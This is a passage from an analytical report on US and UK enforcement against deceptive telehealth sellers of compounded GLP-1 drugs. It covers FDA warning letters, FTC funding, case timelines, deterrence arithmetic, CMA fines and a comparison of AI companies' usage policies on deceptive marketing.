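The FDA has reached many more companies than the FTC, but its letters are a much weaker tool. On September 9, 2025, it announced a campaign against misleading drug advertising, with thousands of letters to drug companies and about 100 cease-and-desist letters. Klock, Werner and colleagues (2025) say in *FDA, HHS Taking Action Against Telehealth's Compounded Drug Advertising* that they had never before seen the agency single out telehealth providers over advertising for compounded products. The FDA objected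 to phrases including "generic" and "Clinically proven ingredients".

The FDA sent another 30 letters to telehealth companies, including Medvi, dated February 20, 2026. It announced 25 more on June 16. The June letters also concerned compounded GLP-1 drugs, according to *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The letters follow a template. Three of them compare as follows:

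| | Join Josie | Zeuss | OrderlyMeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 20, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | June 8, 2026 |
| Addressed to | An email address; no street address | The Corporation Trust Center in Wilmington, Delaware | The chief medical officer, in Decatur, Georgia |
| Branding | Its name on pictured labels | Its name on pictured labels | Its logo on pictured labels |
| Claims quoted | Same active ingredient as Wegovy and Zepbound | "Proven Weight Loss"; batches tested for "efficacy and safety" | "FDA-licensed pharmacy" |
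| Time to reply | 15 working days | 15 working days | 15 business days |

The FDA's letters *Join Josie MARCS-CMS 717986* (2026) and *Zeuss LLC dba Zeuss MARCS-CMS 717985* (2026) have consecutive reference numbers and are almost identical apart from the company details, the drugs and the quoted claims. The FDA had looked at both companies' websites in December 2025, and neither letter mentions testing the drugs.

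A template lets a small team write to 30 companies on the same day, which is sensible when many of them make the same claims. But it also led the FDA to give the same explanation for very different claims. The FDA told both a company that claimed the "same active ingredient" and one that claimed to test every batch for efficacy that their claims implied FDA approval or evaluation. The first claim may be true, but the second is much harder to believe, because showing that a drug works takes a study in patients.

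In each letter, the FDA asked for a written account of what the company had done to fix the problems and prevent new ones. It suggested naming the pharmacies that make the drugs, supplying a sample label, and removing or justifying the claims. It did not ask the companies to refund past customers or tell them that the claims were misleading. It also threatened seizure or an injunction, as it did in its letter to Medvi.

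The companies' addresses suggest that the FDA could have difficulty pursuing them. It published no street address for Join Josie, and the one for Zeuss belongs to a business that accepts legal mail for many Delaware companies. In June the FDA wrote to a named officer of OrderlyMeds, so in that case it at least has a person to pursue.

The FDA publishes the letters, which puts other sellers on notice. But the September 2025 letters objected to "same active ingredient" claims, and in December the agency found the phrase on Join Josie's website and on a website carrying Medvi's name. Those sellers may not have noticed the earlier letters, or may not have seen a letter as much of a threat. It is unclear whether any recipient has since faced a seizure, an injunction or a prosecution over the claims in its letter.

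### The dispute over compounded GLP-1 drugs

Some people doubt that driving these sellers out of business would help patients. Foley & Lardner's *GLP‑1 Compliance* attributes the market for compounded versions to high demand, limited supply and high prices. Supply has recovered, but price still matters. Diane Kinkade, the 72-year-old who bought compounded tirzepatide online, saved nearly $1,800 a year compared with the manufacturer's price. Some people who lose access to the cheaper version would presumably stop treatment. A few patients also need a compounded drug for medical reasons.

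One safety concern is that the FDA does not check compounded drugs before they are sold. Another is how easily people can get them. Perrone describes a study of nearly 50 telehealth companies selling GLP-1 drugs. Fewer than a third required a live conversation with a clinician, and only slightly more than half asked about eating disorders, which these drugs can cause or worsen. Reshma Ramachandran, the Yale doctor who led the study, said that most of the time the prescription went through automatically.

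That finding is evidence about prescribing more than about compounding. Careless screening by questionnaire is just as dangerous when the customer gets real Wegovy, and a careful clinician can prescribe a compounded drug responsibly. The two sides also judge fast approvals differently, because approval within minutes is good access for someone the drug suits but poor care for someone with an eating disorder. Without figures on how often each happens, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

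Critics often complain that enforcement protects drug makers, which do benefit because fewer copies mean more sales of the original. Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy, ended a two-month-old partnership with Hims & Hers in 2025 and accused it of putting patients at risk, according to the press release in National Law Review. The concern may be sincere, but Novo also had a commercial reason to raise it.

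The critics' best example is the FDA's objection to the phrase "same active ingredient". If the phrase is true, it tells customers something useful about a cheaper product, and removing it makes the brand look more different than it is. The FDA answers that customers will take the phrase to mean the agency has evaluated the copy. The phrase may also be false, since Foley & Lardner warn sellers to check that they are using the ingredient in the approved drug and not a related salt. Keeping the phrase but stating plainly beside it that the FDA hasn't approved the product might satisfy both sides, although the letters don't say whether the agency would accept that.

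Other evidence counts against the complaint. The September 2025 campaign also targeted drug companies' own advertising. Besides protecting profits, the rule against copying gives companies a reason to run large trials, which few would pay for if a competitor could sell the same drug without them. Much of what the FDA and FTC have challenged would mislead customers whoever made the drug, including fake testimonials and hidden fees, which do not make treatment cheaper.

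The conflict is sharper when the FDA acts against the pharmacies, as in its September 2026 warning to a major compounder about excessive copying of drugs. One pharmacy can supply many storefronts, so this could remove more products than dozens of letters about website claims. It would also cut off customers of sellers who had advertised honestly, because the FDA is objecting to the number of copies made, not to how they were advertised.

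## How many cases can the agencies bring, and how long does each take?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed 49 new consumer protection complaints in the fiscal year ending September 2025, 40 in federal court and nine before its in-house judges, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Its consumer protection targets that year included Amazon, Uber, a chain of gyms and a maker of toy robots. A case against a telehealth seller competes with all of these for the same lawyers.

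### The FTC's money and staff

The FTC's budget fell by about a tenth in 2026, and the agency has asked Congress to reverse the cut.

| Fiscal year | Total budget | Planned staff | For consumer protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $425.7 million | 1,183 | $213.2 million, 583 staff |
| 2026, enacted | $383.6 million | 1,100 | $194.6 million, 551 staff |
| 2027, requested | $426.7 million | 1,183 | $213.7 million, 583 staff |

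The staff numbers are full-time positions in the Federal Trade Commission's plans, and actual numbers can differ. In 2025 the agency employed the equivalent of 1,224 full-time people. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* gives the 2026 plan as 1,100 staff and describes that as 15% below the January 2025 level, which implies nearly 1,300 staff at that time.

Congress gave the FTC the amount the agency requested for fiscal year 2026, but the funding came late. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Services and General Government (FSGG) FY2026 Appropriations* (2026) records that the agency's funding lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again for a few days before the full-year law of February 3, 2026. Lapses like these usually send many civil staff home.

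Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget. In April, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a bill covering the FTC (*Committee Approves FY27 Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would hold the agency at $384 million, $43 million below its request (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *Financial Services and General Government*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on November 16. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, and Trapnell (*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026) expected another extension at existing levels. The FTC will therefore probably stay on its smaller budget into early 2027.

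Only some of the consumer protection staff work on deceptive marketing. At the 2025 level of funding, the FTC had 69 people for advertising practices, 75 for marketing practices (which covers much of its fraud work), and 59 for enforcing existing orders, or 203 in total. If the 2026 cut fell evenly, about 190 of those positions remain.

The Federal Trade Commission also has to enforce the new Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent. It expected this to take 19 staff and $10 million in the first year, and the money had to come out of its smaller 2026 budget. The agency's other stated priorities include ticket prices, children's safety online and what it calls censorship by technology companies. Some of these may well deserve the attention, but they leave less staff time and money for diet drug cases.

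Adding the staff who work on privacy and financial practices gives 348 people in the five main enforcement areas, or about seven for each new complaint filed in 2025. This overstates how many people a new case needs, because the same staff also fight older lawsuits, monitor old orders and write rules. Still, a company with two employees could easily occupy more than two people at the FTC.

### Can a smaller FTC do the job?

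In May 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Congress that the reduced budget would let the agency "continue to meet the ongoing challenges of its mission". He used the same words about the larger 2027 budget in a letter in April 2026, so the phrase is probably a formality.

There are better arguments for a smaller agency. The number of new complaints fell only from 55 in fiscal 2024 to 49 in 2025, and the 2025 cases included a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon. The FTC also ended 2025 with $62 million in uncommitted funds, more than the $42 million cut, though that money can't pay salaries indefinitely. Another plan is to train the agency's own economists to testify in court in place of expensive outside experts.

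By June 2026 Ferguson was arguing for more staff. "I just need the bodies," the chairman told MLex (2026), explaining that even consumer protection cases that used to be cheap now need experts and terabytes of data. Ferguson also said the lower budget request for 2026 reflected Republicans' unhappiness with the FTC they inherited from the previous administration. If so, the $383.6 million request was based more on objections to the agency's politics than on an estimate of what its work would cost.

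Critics of the cuts come from both parties. House Democrats say that underfunding the FTC leaves consumers vulnerable to scams. *Fund the FTC* (Schweppe, 2026) is by a conservative who worked at the agency under Chairman Ferguson and admires him. Schweppe thinks the 2026 cuts have "undeniably had an impact on the agency's capacity", and has joined other conservatives in asking Congress for $575 million. But Schweppe doesn't name an investigation that the FTC dropped or delayed for lack of money.

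The cuts have probably weakened the agency, given that its chairman is now asking for more people, but the size of the effect is unknown. The fall from 55 complaints to 49 can't be used to measure it, because fiscal 2025 ended before the smaller budget began. Complaint counts are also a crude measure, since the case against Amazon and the one against NextMed count equally.

Schweppe's group also argues that the FTC pays for itself, because the Amazon settlement covered its annual budget several times over. The settlement did cover that much, but this supports suing companies like Amazon more than it supports suing small sellers. The FTC's 2027 request includes about $239,000 in pay and benefits per position, so NextMed's $150,000 payment would cover one employee for less than eight months. An agency that had to justify its budget by the money it brought in would not pursue companies like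 NextMed.

### Letters from the FDA

Two FDA offices share the work on compounded GLP-1 drugs, one that reviews prescription drug promotion and one that oversees compounding. It is unclear how many of their staff look at telehealth websites, so the number of warning letters is a better guide to how much the agency can do. Between September 2025 and June 2026, the FDA sent more than 100 warning letters about the marketing of these drugs, roughly twice as many as the new complaints the FTC files in a year on all consumer protection subjects.

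The comparison makes the FDA look more productive than it is, because a letter written from a template takes far less work than a lawsuit. After sending the letters, someone has to read the replies, check each website again and decide what to do about the companies that changed nothing, and that work grows with the number of companies. The FDA may be able to send letters faster than it can follow them up, which would help explain why it is hard to find a recipient that has faced anything worse than a letter.

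The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders and payment companies, is unlikely to take over any of this work. Its acting director, Russell Vought, told a House panel that the bureau shouldn't "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*.

### From the first complaint to the refund

An FTC case usually starts with complaints, though a news story or a tip from a competitor can also prompt one. The FTC's complaint database received more than 9.2 million reports in fiscal 2025. They cover identity theft and unwanted calls as well as fraud, and many describe the same few schemes, so the total is not a count of possible cases. Staff have to find the companies behind the reports and decide which are worth pursuing.

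Complaints are also slow to reveal some kinds of deception. A customer who can't cancel a subscription will notice the problem by the next card statement, but someone who bought a drug because "Dr. Spencer Langford MD" recommended it may never find out that no such doctor exists. The FTC is therefore likely to hear about bad billing before it hears about invented endorsers, even when the same company is responsible for both.

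Once FTC staff choose a target, months can pass before they read any documents. They can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena and can require documents, data and written answers. The company's lawyers can negotiate over how much to hand over, or formally ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it.

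Reading the evidence takes longer than it used to. In its 2026 request, the FTC said that its on-site storage was insufficient for its current investigations and that its data was growing by 15% a year. At that rate, the amount doubles every five years. A two-person company will have few internal emails, but with AI it can produce thousands of versions of an advertisement, and its affiliates can produce more. Investigators don't need to read every version, and in the LeadClick case they concentrated on the affiliate sites that had sent LeanSpa the most people. But they must show which claims customers saw and who was responsible for them, which is harder when sales pass through several businesses.

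The Hims & Hers investigation gives some idea of how long a case takes. Nearly a year passed between the first press reports of the investigation and the lawsuit, not counting any work done before the press found out.

After the investigation, staff recommend a settlement or a lawsuit, and the commissioners vote. A settlement avoids a trial, but the two sides have to agree on the facts alleged, the wording of the order and what the company can afford. The public gets 30 days to comment on a settlement in the FTC's in-house system before the final vote. NextMed's settlement took five months to become final, and the six-week funding lapse may have caused some of the delay.

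Lawsuits can move at very different speeds. In the LeanSpa case, the court froze the defendants' money within a week because the FTC asked for emergency relief. LeadClick fought the case against it, which lasted more than four years.

An order creates more work because someone has to check that the company obeys it. In fiscal 2025 the FTC reviewed more than 360 matters involving about 1,700 defendants. If only the 59 people in enforcement did this, each would have had about 29 defendants to watch, alongside any contempt cases. New orders add to that load every year, and each one stays in it until it expires.

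Refunds come last and have become harder to win. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the part of the FTC Act the agency had long used to get refunds in court doesn't allow them. The FTC now relies mainly on section 19, which lets it go straight to court for money if a company broke a specific rule, such as the one against fake reviews, or the law on subscription billing. For ordinary deception, it generally has to win an in-house order first and then show in court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The Fifth Circuit's ruling in *Intuit* could block that route in Texas and neighbouring states, because it keeps deceptive-advertising claims away from the in-house judges. The FTC therefore has a strong reason to include a billing claim wherever it can.

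The FTC then has to collect the money, find the customers and work out what each is owed. Sensa's customers got their cheques 11 months after the settlement. LeanSpa's customers got theirs in two rounds, one year and five years after its settlement. The FTC says Amazon's $1.5 billion in refunds will take a few years to pay out.

### How long did three companies have?

The table gives each agency's response time from both the start of the practice and the first outside report. Counting from the start shows how long customers were exposed, but it includes time when no agency could have known about the practice, so counting from the report is fairer to the agencies. The table also separates an agency's first public action from the first action that legally bound the company.

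| | Medvi | NextMed | LeanSpa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice began | September 2024 at the earliest | Early 2022 | By September 2010 |
| First known outside report | May 2025, Futurism | Late 2022, Better Business Bureau | November 2010, Better Business Bureau |
| First public agency action | FDA letter of February 20, 2026, published March 3 | FTC settlement announced July 14, 2025 | FTC lawsuit of November 7, 2011 |
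| First binding action | None made public by early December 2026 | Final order, December 2025 | Asset freeze, November 2011 |
| **From the start to a binding action** | **Up to 27 months so far** | **Nearly four years** | **14 months** |
| **From the first report to a binding action** | **About a year and a half so far** | **About three years** | **12 months** |

The 27-month lag for Medvi is measured from the company's launch. Nobody has shown that its website used altered photographs from the first day, so the true lag may be shorter. The outside reports also differ. Futurism published its findings, whereas the Better Business Bureau wrote to NextMed about complaints, and it is unclear when the FTC learned of them.

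By its own standards, the FDA responded to Medvi fairly quickly, publishing its letter about three months after examining medvi.io. But it didn't examine the site until seven months after Futurism's article, so most of the nine months between the article and the letter passed before the FDA recorded any violation. It may have been watching Medvi earlier, but if it wasn't, writing the letter faster would have saved only a few weeks.

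It is debatable whether the letter should end the count. The branded bottles apparently disappeared from Medvi's homepage afterwards, so the letter probably had some effect. But it wasn't binding, and it didn't cover the invented doctors or the photographs. HCG Diet Direct, which sold hormone drops, carried on after its warning letter, and a binding order took another 26 months.

A delay also does more harm when the company is growing quickly. In an average month of 2025, Medvi took in more than LeanSpa allegedly did in its entire run. At its average 2025 sales rate, Medvi would have sold about $300 million of products in the nine months between Futurism's article and the FDA's letter. Some of those customers would surely have bought without deception, so $300 million is not a measure of harm.

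Three cases are too few to show whether agencies are getting slower, and all three involve companies that an agency eventually noticed. A seller that shut down before anyone acted has no response lag to measure, so even a longer list of known cases would make the agencies look faster than they are.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

If new schemes appear faster than an agency can close cases, the number waiting grows every year:

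**backlog at the end of the year = backlog at the start + new schemes − cases closed**

As a made-up example, suppose an agency closes 40 cases a year while 60 new deceptive schemes appear. Suppose also that each scheme runs until the agency reaches it, and that the agency picks cases at random from those waiting.

| Year | Waiting at the start | New schemes | Cases closed | Waiting at the end | Chance of being reached that year |
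|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| 5 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 29% |

The agency brings as many cases in year 5 as in year 1, but a seller's chance of being caught that year has more than halved. If the agency took cases in order of arrival instead, it would take two and a half years to reach a scheme that started at the end of year 5. Even if it doubled its capacity to 80 cases a year, it would need five years to clear the backlog of 100.

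A 10% cut in capacity, about the size of the FTC's budget cut, would leave 120 schemes waiting after five years instead of 100. If the number of new schemes doubled to 120 a year and the budget stayed the same, 400 would be waiting, and a scheme's chance of being reached in year 5 would be 9%. So if AI does let many more deceptive businesses start, its effect on the backlog could be far larger than that of any budget change Congress is debating for 2027, and restoring the budget would help but not come close to offsetting it.

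Agencies don't choose cases at random, and one case can deal with many schemes. In 2011 the FTC sued ten fake news operations at once, and a case against a white-label provider might affect a dozen storefronts. Schemes also end without agency action, when the advertising stops working or a payment processor drops the seller. This leaves agencies with fewer schemes to pursue, but by then customers have already paid.

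It is also unclear whether the number of schemes is rising. The FTC says its data show "a relatively static number of reports but soaring reported losses". This is weak evidence about businesses like Medvi, because many of the reports concern ordinary crime and customers who don't know they were misled don't file any. But for now, the data fit schemes taking more money better than they fit a large rise in the number of schemes.

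If that is right, an agency can do a lot of good by pursuing the largest sellers first. In the example, if five of the 60 new schemes had half the customers, closing those five would take an eighth of the agency's yearly capacity. But recognising them in time is difficult, because even Medvi would have looked like any other small telehealth company in its first month.

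## Are the penalties large enough to deter?

An agency that catches few sellers could in theory make up for it by punishing those few more heavily. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard version of this argument in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the paper, assumes that people break the law when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and money. For someone who cares only about the average result, breaking the law stops paying when:

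**chance of getting caught × penalty > gain**

The gain is what a seller earns by deceiving customers, beyond what it would have earned honestly. The penalty is everything the seller loses after getting caught, including any profits it has to give back. Taking back the gain is not enough to deter deception if sellers might not get caught. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, a seller that only has to return the gain still keeps 90% of it on average.

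Becker's own formula allows for people's attitudes to risk. If Y is the income from the offence, p the chance of getting caught, f the penalty and U the value a person puts on money, then:

**expected value of the offence = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)**

For someone who values every dollar equally, this reduces to Y − pf, which gives the simpler condition above. A smaller penalty will deter a cautious person, but it takes a larger one to deter a gambler.

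Judges have long thought that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Becker points out that, under this theory, they are right only if offenders like risk. Two early studies of seven serious crimes, including robbery and burglary, usually found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect. It is unclear whether that holds for people who start online companies, though many founders are presumably comfortable with risk.

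### How large would the penalty have to be?

Suppose a false claim brings a seller an extra $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The penalty would have to exceed $10 million for the claim to lose the seller money on average.

Delay raises the figure, because the seller can use the money in the meantime. If the penalty comes three years later and the seller can earn 10% a year, $10 million is worth only about $7.5 million today. The formula becomes:

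**penalty needed = gain × (1 + yearly return)^years of delay ÷ chance of getting caught**

The penalty would now need to be $13.3 million to deter the seller in the example, or $22 million if the seller could earn 30% a year by reinvesting in a fast-growing business.

Medvi reported a profit of $65 million for 2025. A company with that profit, all of it from deception, would need to face these penalties:

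| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed at once | Penalty needed after three years, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $65 million | $87 million |
| 50% | $130 million | $173 million |
| 25% | $260 million | $346 million |
| 10% | $650 million | $865 million |
| 5% | $1.3 billion | $1.73 billion |

These figures are too high for Medvi, since no court has found that it deceived anyone and it would have earned some of the profit with honest advertising. If a fifth of the profit had depended on deception, a 10% chance of getting caught would call for a penalty of $130 million. The true chance is unknown. In the previous section's hypothetical backlog, the chance of getting caught fell to between 9% and 29% a year.

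Even so, the larger penalties are more than such a company could pay. Medvi's total profit since its launch was $70 million to $80 million, according to The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times profile. Actual penalties can be far smaller. NextMed, the weight-loss company that settled with the FTC, has to pay $150,000. If sellers had a 10% chance of getting caught, a penalty of that size would deter only those who expected to gain less than $15,000.

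### What the FTC can take, and when

The 2021 *AMG* decision stopped the FTC from getting refunds directly in court for ordinary deception. This took away the agency's main way to get money for a first offence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed an order requiring Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC had accused his companies, which made small, short-term, high-interest payday loans, of deceiving borrowers. The agency had relied on section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which mentions only a "permanent injunction", and the Court read that as an order about future conduct. The Court also reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have written section 19, which allows refunds under certain conditions, if the FTC could already get refunds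 without meeting those conditions. It left it to Congress to address complaints about the result.

According to an FTC memo on its powers (2025), the agency can still seek refunds for customers' losses in some cases and civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government, in others.

| What the seller did | Order to stop | Refunds | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a false advertisement, first offence | Yes | Only after an in-house order and a further lawsuit | No |
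| Did so after the FTC sent it a notice of an earlier ruling | Yes | Only after an in-house order and a further lawsuit | Yes, if it actually knew the practice was unlawful |
| Broke a specific FTC rule or the subscription law | Yes | Directly from a court | Yes, if it knew or should have known |
| Broke an FTC order that already bound it | Yes | A court can add further relief | Yes |

A company that invents an average weight loss of 53 pounds may owe no fine the first time. The penalties rise sharply once an order is in place. Each day that a company keeps disobeying the order can count as a separate violation, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*.

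There is a reasonable case for sparing first offenders, though it is weak for sellers who invent customers or make up figures, since they hardly need a warning. Honest sellers can't always predict where the FTC will draw the line, because the general ban covers anything "likely to mislead". A penalty large enough to deter the worst sellers might also discourage careful ones from making true and useful claims. Becker didn't argue for stopping every offence either, because enforcement and punishment have costs.

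The FTC can still get large sums through settlements. In November 2026 the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million in redress (Newsroom America, 2026). The allegations included broken shipping promises and suppressed reviews, both of which specific FTC rules cover. A company that faces only a false-advertising claim has less reason to pay.

### Fake reviews and subscriptions

Two laws are especially useful against online sellers because they carry fines for a first offence. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) covers subscription billing. The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews and reviews that misrepresent a customer's experience. It also bars companies from passing off their own websites as independent sources of reviews, according to BCLP's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026).

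The maximum penalty under either is $53,088 per violation, as National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) explains. The online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), still gave that figure in July 2026. The amount normally rises with inflation each January, but it didn't in 2026 because the government shutdown had left officials without the October price data they needed, according to the White House budget office's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

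At $53,088 each, penalties for 1,225 violations would wipe out a $65 million profit, and penalties for about 12,250 would reach the $650 million in the table. If a court counted each of 250,000 customers as a violation, the maximum would be over $13 billion. The legal maximum is clearly high enough for any seller that breaks one of these two laws, but the FTC can usually prove and collect far less.

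Whether the reviews rule applies depends on what the seller lies about. An invented customer with an invented weight loss appears to be exactly what it bans. The rule applies less clearly to an invented doctor because it is mainly about customers, so the FTC might have to rely on the general ban on deception. A false average or an exaggerated claim about a drug is ordinary deception, covered by the general ban. No agency has accused Medvi of breaking the reviews rule.

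Before it can collect a penalty, the FTC must also show what the seller knew or should have known. A founder who let AI write and select thousands of advertisements might truthfully say they never saw the fake testimonial among them. That would be a weak defence under the reviews rule, because the FTC can rely on what the seller should have known from the circumstances. It would be stronger against a penalty based on a notice of an earlier ruling, because that penalty requires actual knowledge. The FTC doesn't have to show knowledge to get refunds under a rule.

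A potential penalty of $53,088 won't deter many sellers until they see somebody pay it, and the FTC has been slow to use the reviews rule. Its first public step, 14 months after the rule took effect, was to send warning letters to ten companies it didn't name, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. On May 11, 2026, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that they are seeking civil penalties and that Minnesota filed a similar suit at the same time.

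### When the company has nothing to take

All of this assumes that the company can pay. Suppose a two-person company earns $1 million by deception, its founders withdraw $900,000, and a court then fines it $13.3 million. If the fine falls only on the company, the court can collect only the remaining $100,000, even if it raises the fine to $50 million.

The problem is worse for founders who start with little. If the most they can lose is what the scheme earned, the expected penalty is smaller than the gain unless they are certain to get caught, so even a very large fine can't deter them by itself.

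A company like Medvi also has little for a court to seize. Medvi spent mainly on fees to its telehealth platforms, then on marketing and software. It is a limited liability company, so its debts don't automatically become its owner's. The founders of such a company could close it, register another and hire the same suppliers. With AI tools, they could probably replace the website and advertisements within days.

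An asset freeze solves part of this by stopping the owners from moving money before the case ends. That worked against LeanSpa, the diet-pill seller, in 2011, but freezes have probably become harder to get since *AMG*. A freeze is meant to keep money available for a later judgment, so a court has less reason to order one if the FTC has only a false-advertising claim, which carries no immediate right to refunds. A claim about reviews or billing does give the court a reason to freeze assets.

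An order that names a founder, as NextMed's does, also applies at the founder's next company, and breaking it brings penalties that a first offence wouldn't. Courts still issue such orders quickly in some cases. Newsroom America (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court halted Digital Forensics Corporation and its chief executive. The FTC alleges that they made false promises to victims of sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) and used deceptive reviews.

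An industry ban can reduce a founder's future income even if they have no money left. If a founder could earn $300,000 a year more in the banned industry than elsewhere, losing that extra income for ten years has a present value of about $1.8 million, at a 10% annual discount rate. Becker's formula includes such restrictions in the penalty.

A founder who can do equally well in another market loses much less from the ban, and these skills transfer easily. Gallagher sold wristwatches by subscription before he sold weight-loss drugs, through a company that hired 60 people and never made a profit. NextMed began as a medical testing business in late 2020 and switched to weight loss in early 2022, according to the FTC's complaint. A ban on selling GLP-1 drugs would leave such founders free to sell supplements or skin care. A ban on subscriptions or customer testimonials would apply in any market,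 but it would also restrict honest work, so courts would need a strong reason to impose one.

### Two obvious defendants

A tiny staff also makes it easier for the FTC to identify whom to sue. An executive at a company with 2,000 employees can say that another department wrote the advertisement, but at a company with two employees, one of the two almost certainly approved it or had the power to stop it. The owner probably also received most of the profit, so the FTC may be able to recover more money from the owner than from the company.

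The FTC does pursue founders. The bill-payment company Doxo and its two co-founders agreed in August 2026 to settle claims about misleading fees and advertisements that impersonated billers. Doxo will pay $2.1 million, according to Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees*. The agency had already won part of the case before a judge, which must have made settling easier.

A small staff makes it easier to identify a defendant, but not as much as the headcount might imply. An employee isn't responsible for the advertising just because the staff is small. Elliot Gallagher's job at Medvi includes filtering messages so that his brother can concentrate, which is little evidence of who controls the marketing. A founder can also claim not to have seen what affiliates published. And having an obvious defendant helps the agency only after it has noticed the company, so it doesn't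 raise the chance of getting caught.

A personal order could still deter a founder far better than a fine on the company. A founder with a house, savings and a career in marketing would be risking more than the loss of a website. For this type of business, I expect a few well-publicised judgments against founders to be a stronger deterrent than another increase in the maximum fine.

### Direct fines in the United Kingdom

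The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine companies for a first offence. Since April 2025 it has been able to rule that a company broke consumer law, fine it and order refunds without going to court, according to White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences*. Fines can reach 10% of a company's sales. Before April 2025, CMA investigations usually ended with companies promising to change and no punishment for past conduct, according to Mondaq's *Consumer law*.

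The CMA issued its first fine, of £473,000, to Euro Car Parks for not answering a July 2025 request for information. It did so without finding that the company had broken consumer law, according to CMS's *Car park operator gets a ticket* (2026). Bristows' *The UK Competition and Markets Authority announces its first ever fine* adds that the company was fined even though it believed the requests were a scam. The power to fine companies for not responding could be useful against small sellers that ignore official letters. The FTC, by contrast, has to ask a court to enforce its demands.

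The first fine for misleading customers came on April 15, 2026. Two driving schools owned by the AA, a motoring association, had used drip pricing, which means revealing compulsory charges only partway through a purchase. They agreed to a fine of £4.2 million and had to refund more than £760,000, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *CMA Drives On with New Consumer Protection Powers* (2026). The investigation had opened only five months earlier, though a contested case would have taken longer.

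That penalty is fairly strong by Becker's test. If the refunds roughly equal what the AA gained, it lost about £5 million for a gain of £760,000. A penalty on that scale would deter any company that thought its chance of getting caught was above about 15%. The AA's real gain may have been larger, because a low advertised price also attracts customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

The chance of getting caught in Britain still seems low. In its first year of direct consumer enforcement, the CMA opened investigations into 14 businesses, sent 157 advisory and warning letters and imposed £4.7 million in fines, according to Gordons' *CMA reflects on its launch of direct consumer enforcement* (2026). By July its fines also included one of £889,200, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026).

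Direct fines let regulators penalise a first offence, but a company with no assets still can't pay them. The AA and Euro Car Parks are established businesses that can pay and can't easily disappear. According to Mayer Brown's *We're Just Getting Started* (2026), the CMA can also hold parent companies responsible. That helps against investors who own a chain of subsidiaries, but not against two founders with no parent company. The United States would also struggle to copy the system after the Fifth Circuit's *Intuit* ruling.

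The cap could also be too low for a very profitable seller. Ten per cent of Medvi's 2025 sales is about $40 million, well below its $65 million profit. If deception had produced all of that profit, the maximum fine would have left Medvi with about $25 million, even if it had been certain to be caught. To deter such a seller, the CMA would also have to order substantial refunds.

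## Do AI companies' usage policies cover deceptive marketing by legal businesses?

An AI company can act against a deceptive seller faster than a regulator can, because it can close the seller's account without going to court. Its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, gives it grounds to do so. The main policies cover deceptive marketing by registered businesses, mostly through general bans on deceit. They forbid invented doctors and altered photographs like those that promoted Medvi. They are much less clear about misleading claims that may be literally true, and there is little public evidence that AI companies enforce the policies against registered businesses.

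### Six policies

Medvi and its advertisers used tools from at least six AI companies. Anthropic's updated *Usage Policy*, which covers Claude, took effect on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's updated *Usage policies* (2026) followed on November 20. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, has covered Grok since August. The other three policies are Runway's *Usage Policy* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Midjourney's undated *Community Guidelines*.

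| | Fraud and deception | Fake reviews | Invented credentials | Impersonation | Health claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam" | Not named | Users may not claim that the AI itself has credentials | Banned | Not named |
| Anthropic | Bans fraud and the promotion of "deceptive products" | Banned | Banned | Banned, including invented people | Bans "false or misleading" information |
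| Google | Bans "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" | Not named | Bans false claims of health expertise made to deceive | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Bans misleading claims about harmful practices made to deceive |
| SpaceXSI | Bans defrauding and scamming | Not named, but bans fabricated endorsements | Banned | Banned if it deceptively copies a real person | Not named |
| Midjourney | Bans images made to deceive or defraud | Not named | Not named | Bans images of real people that could harm them | Not named |
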